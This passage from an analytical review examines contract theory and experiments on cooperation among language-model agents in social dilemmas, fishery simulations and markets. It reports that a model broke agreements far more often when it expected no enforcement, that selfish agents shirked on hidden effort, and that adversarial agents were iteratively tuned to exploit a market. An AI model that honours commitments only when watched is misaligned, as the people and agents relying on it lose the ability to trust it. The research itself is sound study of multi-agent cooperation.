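- **Defection leaves no evidence.** If nobody can observe how much water each agent takes, any fine or reward is the same whether A takes a small or a large amount. In a dry year A therefore takes a large amount and gains 2.
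- **Penalties are too small.** If the contract can make defecting at most 1.5 less attractive, it can't offset a gain of 2.

Either condition would make contracts fail even if every year were dry. The conditions are hidden actions and weak penalties, which are different problems from being unable to tell situations apart. Huang and colleagues list further reasons why real contracts are incomplete, including the cost of writing clauses, states too complex to describe, and deliberate vagueness, but they don't prove that these reasons make a setting strictly incontractible.

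The best-known challenge to the whole approach is Maskin and Tirole's *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argue that being unable to describe future states need not limit a contract if the parties can estimate the probabilities of their possible future payoffs, because the contract can then refer to payoffs instead of physical events. They report that most models in the literature meet their theorem's assumptions, but they also give examples that don't.

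The challenge has limits. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) stresses that the parties may still do worse than under a contract that covers every contingency, because contracts can be incomplete for other reasons. Huang and colleagues reply that the result depends on the parties being able to commit not to renegotiate, which other economists dispute. Their case is strongest for hidden actions, where the parties lack evidence that better descriptions would not supply.

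### Whether the loss has a minimum size

Huang and colleagues also claim that one minimum loss applies to every available mechanism:

Δ(M) ≥ p_min × γ

Here p_min is the probability of the least likely state, and γ is the smallest loss in W from any combination of choices that isn't best. In the reservoir example, p_min is 0.5 and γ is 1, so the minimum would be 0.5 if the setting were strictly incontractible.

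The bound follows if agents don't randomise. In at least one state, even the best equilibrium is not the best combination of choices, so it loses at least γ, and that state has probability at least p_min. But an equilibrium in which agents randomise can put nearly all the probability on the best outcome and lose much less than γ.

Suppose two partners can each work, at a cost of 3, or shirk. Their output is worth 8 if both work, 4 if one does and 0 if neither does, so W is 2, 1 or 0. A contract can divide the output and move money between the partners, but its terms can depend only on total output. For both to work for certain, each must lose at least 3 when output falls from 8 to 4. Their losses would add up to at least 6, but output falls by only 4. So without randomising, they can't get a W above 1.

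Suppose A shirks one time in a hundred. The contract gives A 3 more when output is 8 than when it is 4, so A is indifferent between working and shirking. That leaves B only 1 more at the higher output, which doesn't cover the cost of working. But output is never 0 while B works, and if B shirks, there is a 1 per cent chance that A shirks too and output is 0. If the contract makes B at least 201 worse off at an output of 0 than at 4, B has no reason to shirk. W then averages 1.99, so the loss is 0.01 instead of the supposed minimum of 1.

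If A shirks more rarely, the loss shrinks further, but the threatened payment has to grow. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, show that a large class of partnerships can come close to efficiency this way, limited only by how much the partners can pay. Showing that every contract loses at least some fixed positive amount therefore requires a further assumption, such as a ban on randomising or a cap on payments.

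### Social dilemmas without a coordination problem

The paper's definition of a social dilemma excludes most of the bad equilibria that can arise among prosocial agents. It requires that switching any agent from defecting to cooperating raises W, whatever the others do, so agents that care only about W will never defect. This is essentially the condition under which, as discussed for common-interest games, only the best equilibrium remains.

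Huang and colleagues give the stag hunt as an example of a social dilemma, but the one from the section on learning violates their definition:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 (W = 8) | 0, 3 (W = 3) |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 (W = 3) | 3, 3 (W = 6) |

If both agents hunt hare and one switches to stag, W falls from 6 to 3. Both hunting hare is therefore an equilibrium, though a bad one, even for agents that care only about W. The cooperation gap is still zero because both hunting stag is already an equilibrium for selfish agents. A measure based on the best equilibrium can't detect this kind of failure.

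The experiments' stag hunts with hidden effort are easier than this one. Huang and colleagues kept only games in which hunting stag alone gives a higher total than both hunting hare, so a prosocial agent doesn't need to trust its partner. Success in these games is evidence that the agents followed a prosocial goal, but not that they can solve a coordination problem.

### Experiments with hidden effort

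The one-shot experiments used scenarios in the style of *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that turns AI risks into stories with the structure of simple games. In one story, two companies that rent out AI models must each decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 such games with five models, covering Prisoner's Dilemmas and stag hunts. Each model played only against a copy of itself.

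The system prompt told agents to maximise their own payoff, told them to maximise the group's, or left the goal unstated. There were also three contract conditions:

- **No contract:** the agents chose without communicating.
- **Unenforced contract:** they negotiated an agreement in ordinary language, over at most five turns.
- **Enforced contract:** they negotiated in the same way, and a separate model turned the agreement into code that could fine agents, transfer payoffs or override their moves.

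In half the games, each agent also chose between high and low effort, a hidden action that no contract could depend on. High effort from both agents is best in all of these games, so they test what happens when a contract can't cover an action, rather than when it can't distinguish two situations.

The table shows how often hidden-effort games ended with the highest possible W, averaged over the five models:

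| | Selfish prompt | Default prompt | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, no contract** | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced contract** | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced contract** | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| **Stag hunt, no contract** | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| **Stag hunt, unenforced contract** | 17% | 94% | 99.5% |
| **Stag hunt, enforced contract** | 32% | 82% | 98% |

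With enforced contracts, prosocial and selfish agents differed by about 60 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt. When contracts could cover everything that mattered, the difference fell to 16 points in both games and was no longer statistically significant. Selfish agents with enforced contracts made the cooperative move in 82 per cent of hidden-effort Prisoner's Dilemmas and 98 per cent of stag hunts, but they often put in low effort.

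These scores exaggerate the loss, because any game that falls even slightly short of the best total counts as a failure. If we apply the paper's formula for hidden effort to the running example, a contract that forces both agents to cooperate leaves them with this game:

| | B makes high effort | B makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes high effort** | 2.67, 2.67 | 2.17, 3 |
| **A makes low effort** | 3, 2.17 | 2, 2 |

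If both agents make high effort, W is 5.33, but each would gain by making less effort. In the equilibria without randomising, one agent makes high effort and the other low, and W is 5.17. Without a contract, selfish agents would defect and W would be 1.33. The contract recovers about 96 per cent of the possible improvement, although this result would score zero in the experiment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63 per cent as much as prosocial agents without contracts. In the stag hunt, they earned 87 per cent as much. The Prisoner's Dilemma figure is well below what the best equilibrium would give in the running example, which suggests that much of the loss came from poor contracts or poor coordination, and that better contracts could have avoided some of it.

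The results for the default prompt also complicate the case against contracts. Agents with no stated goal rarely reached the best outcome without a contract, but they usually did after negotiating one, even though nobody could check their effort. Enforcing the contract brought no further improvement on average. Negotiation may have made the agents more cooperative, but the wording of the task may have done so too. Huang and colleagues' printed example of the prompt for the unenforced condition includes an instruction to honour the commitment.

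A smaller test kept a contract's terms fixed and varied whether the model expected enforcement. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, was told either that the contract would be enforced or that it would not. In one-shot games, it broke the contract 4 per cent of the time when it expected enforcement and 27 per cent of the time when it didn't.

### Contracts for a shared fishery

Huang and colleagues also ran 900 simulations of a fishery in which five agents share a lake. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced the simulation under the name GovSim, and even the best model in that study kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) added elections and found that groups with elected leaders had 55 per cent higher welfare on average than groups without leaders.

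The contract version starts with 100 tons of fish and lasts up to twelve months. Each month the agents fish, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely. In a second version the growth rate varies unpredictably. The agents discuss possible rules every month and adopt any that wins three of the five votes.

Across all the contract conditions, groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish agents and kept the lake alive about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the total catch by about 30 tons. Enforced contracts didn't raise it, and with steady growth they lowered it by about 28 tons.

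The agents often wrote limits that were far too strict. In one run, a group using OpenAI's GPT-4o allowed each agent only 1.5 tons a month until the stock reached 75 tons. With 70 tons in the lake, the five agents could have taken 20 tons in total and the lake would still have been full the next month, but the contract allowed only 7.5. Agents also tended to keep emergency limits after the emergency had passed. When a contract was provably wasteful, they renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds.

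When the fish stock grew steadily, a contract could have specified the best catch exactly, so incompleteness doesn't explain these losses. Random growth need not make a contract much worse, since its code could read the current stock and adjust the limit each month. The fishery experiments are therefore better evidence about how well models write rules than about the theorem.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had agents write the laws of a similar fishery as code. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0 to 2.5 per cent.

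The agents could write laws that would have saved the group, such as laws removing a member, but usually voted them down. In a controlled test, the same removal law passed 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, mostly because agents voted to share the reserve instead of removing anyone.

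### Estimating λ from a model's choices

Huang and colleagues estimated each model's social weight λ from the simple one-shot games, with the default prompt and no contract. They assumed that a model usually picks the action with the higher value of its own payoff plus λW, but sometimes makes mistakes, and that it expects its partner to do the same. They then chose the λ and error rate that best fitted each model's choices across 30 scenarios.

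| Model | Estimated λ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.11 | 0 to 0.36 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 0 | 0 to 0.05 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 | 0 to 0.20 |
| **GPT-4o** | 4.10 | 3.28 to 10 |

In the running example, mutual cooperation requires a λ of 2, so only GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, would meet the threshold. Its estimate of 4.10 is imprecise, because a model that puts a large weight on W but makes many mistakes behaves much like one that puts less weight on W and makes fewer. Huang and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound. Their method doesn't allow negative values, but a negative value would have fitted GPT-5.4 Mini's choices better. It would mean that the model would give up some of its own payoff to lower the total.

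A λ near zero doesn't mean a model will behave selfishly everywhere. Under the default prompt, the same models usually reached the best outcome after negotiating, even when effort was hidden. Choices also depend on how a game is presented. Cobben and colleagues tested models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which two drivers each hope the other will swerve, and found that adding explicit payoffs to a story lowered the share of choices that maximised W by an average of 10.6 percentage points. With only the payoffs and no story, models nearly always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The scenarios used to estimate λ included explicit payoffs, so the estimates may not apply in other settings.

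### What the prosocial prompt leaves open

The prosocial agents in these experiments cared about the group because they were prompted to. In the fishery, the prompt defined an agent's reward as the group's total catch. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can follow such an instruction in a small game, but not that training can give a model this goal or that the goal would persist if a user told the model to put the user first.

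The gains also depend on which other agents are present. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can make a group collapse while doing better than the others. In the running example, an agent that cares only about W cooperates even with an agent that is certain to defect, and gets 0 while the defector gets 5. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect each other's source code for evidence of prosociality before working together. This would be fairly easy if the prosocial goal were written in a prompt, but much harder if training had built it into the model's weights.

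In every game tested, the outcome with the highest total was also fair and good for each agent. The tests therefore leave out the hardest case for W as a goal, in which the highest total leaves one agent with nothing.

### Other tests of mechanisms on language models

*CoopEval* tested selfish agents under rules that could cover every relevant action. Six models played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. In the table, 0 per cent means that the agents did as well as if everyone had defected, and 100 per cent as well as if everyone had cooperated:

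| Mechanism | Average result |
|---|---|
| **None** | 7% |
| **Reputation, with detailed histories** | 23% |
| **Reputation, with simple histories** | 32% |
| **Repeated play** | 59% |
| **Mediator** | 70% |
| **Contract** | 80% |

An agent could let a mediator choose its move, and the mediator's choice depended on which other agents had also delegated to it. A contract moved points between agents according to their actions. The agents proposed and voted on the terms of both. The results support the view that selfish agents can do well when a contract covers everything that matters.

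In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, but universal defection is also an equilibrium under each. The differences in the table therefore reflect which behaviour the models settled on. These differences shrank when the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most points, and repeated play, mediation and contracts all reached about 99 per cent or more.

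Cobben and colleagues covered a wider range of games, with 1,535 scenarios and 15 models. Each model again played against itself, with no stated selfish goal. On average, the models reached the highest total in 61 per cent of scenarios:

| Game | Reached the highest total |
|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 47% |
| **Battle of the Sexes** | 47% |
| **Stag hunt** | 57% |
| **Chicken** | 77% |
| **Coordination** | 80% |
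| **No conflict** | 100% |

In Battle of the Sexes, agents want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Models scored low in this game and in the stag hunt, which is further evidence that cooperation can fail for lack of coordination. They did well in the pure coordination game partly because they tended to choose whichever option came first. Shuffling the options lowered their score by about 10 points.

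The researchers then added a description of a mechanism to the prompts of six models. Describing a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each agent raised the share of best outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent, but describing contracts raised it by only 3 points. Contracts did much better in *CoopEval*, where the agents wrote them and the game enforced them. In Chicken, descriptions of contracts made outcomes worse. Both drivers were told that the other would swerve. Models often responded by going straight, which is a selfish driver's best response to that information, and crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent.

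Mediation also did best in the market simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). Eighteen selfish agents had to trade goods, and each could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The mediator could carry out a trade for agents that delegated it to the mediator, or cancel the trade. Ng and Shen then added hostile agents and repeatedly improved the hostile agents' instructions. The best attack lowered the honest agents' payoffs by 13 per cent, but trade never collapsed. The simulation recorded every failure to deliver, so the attackers could not exploit hidden effort, which had weakened the contracts in Huang and colleagues' experiments.
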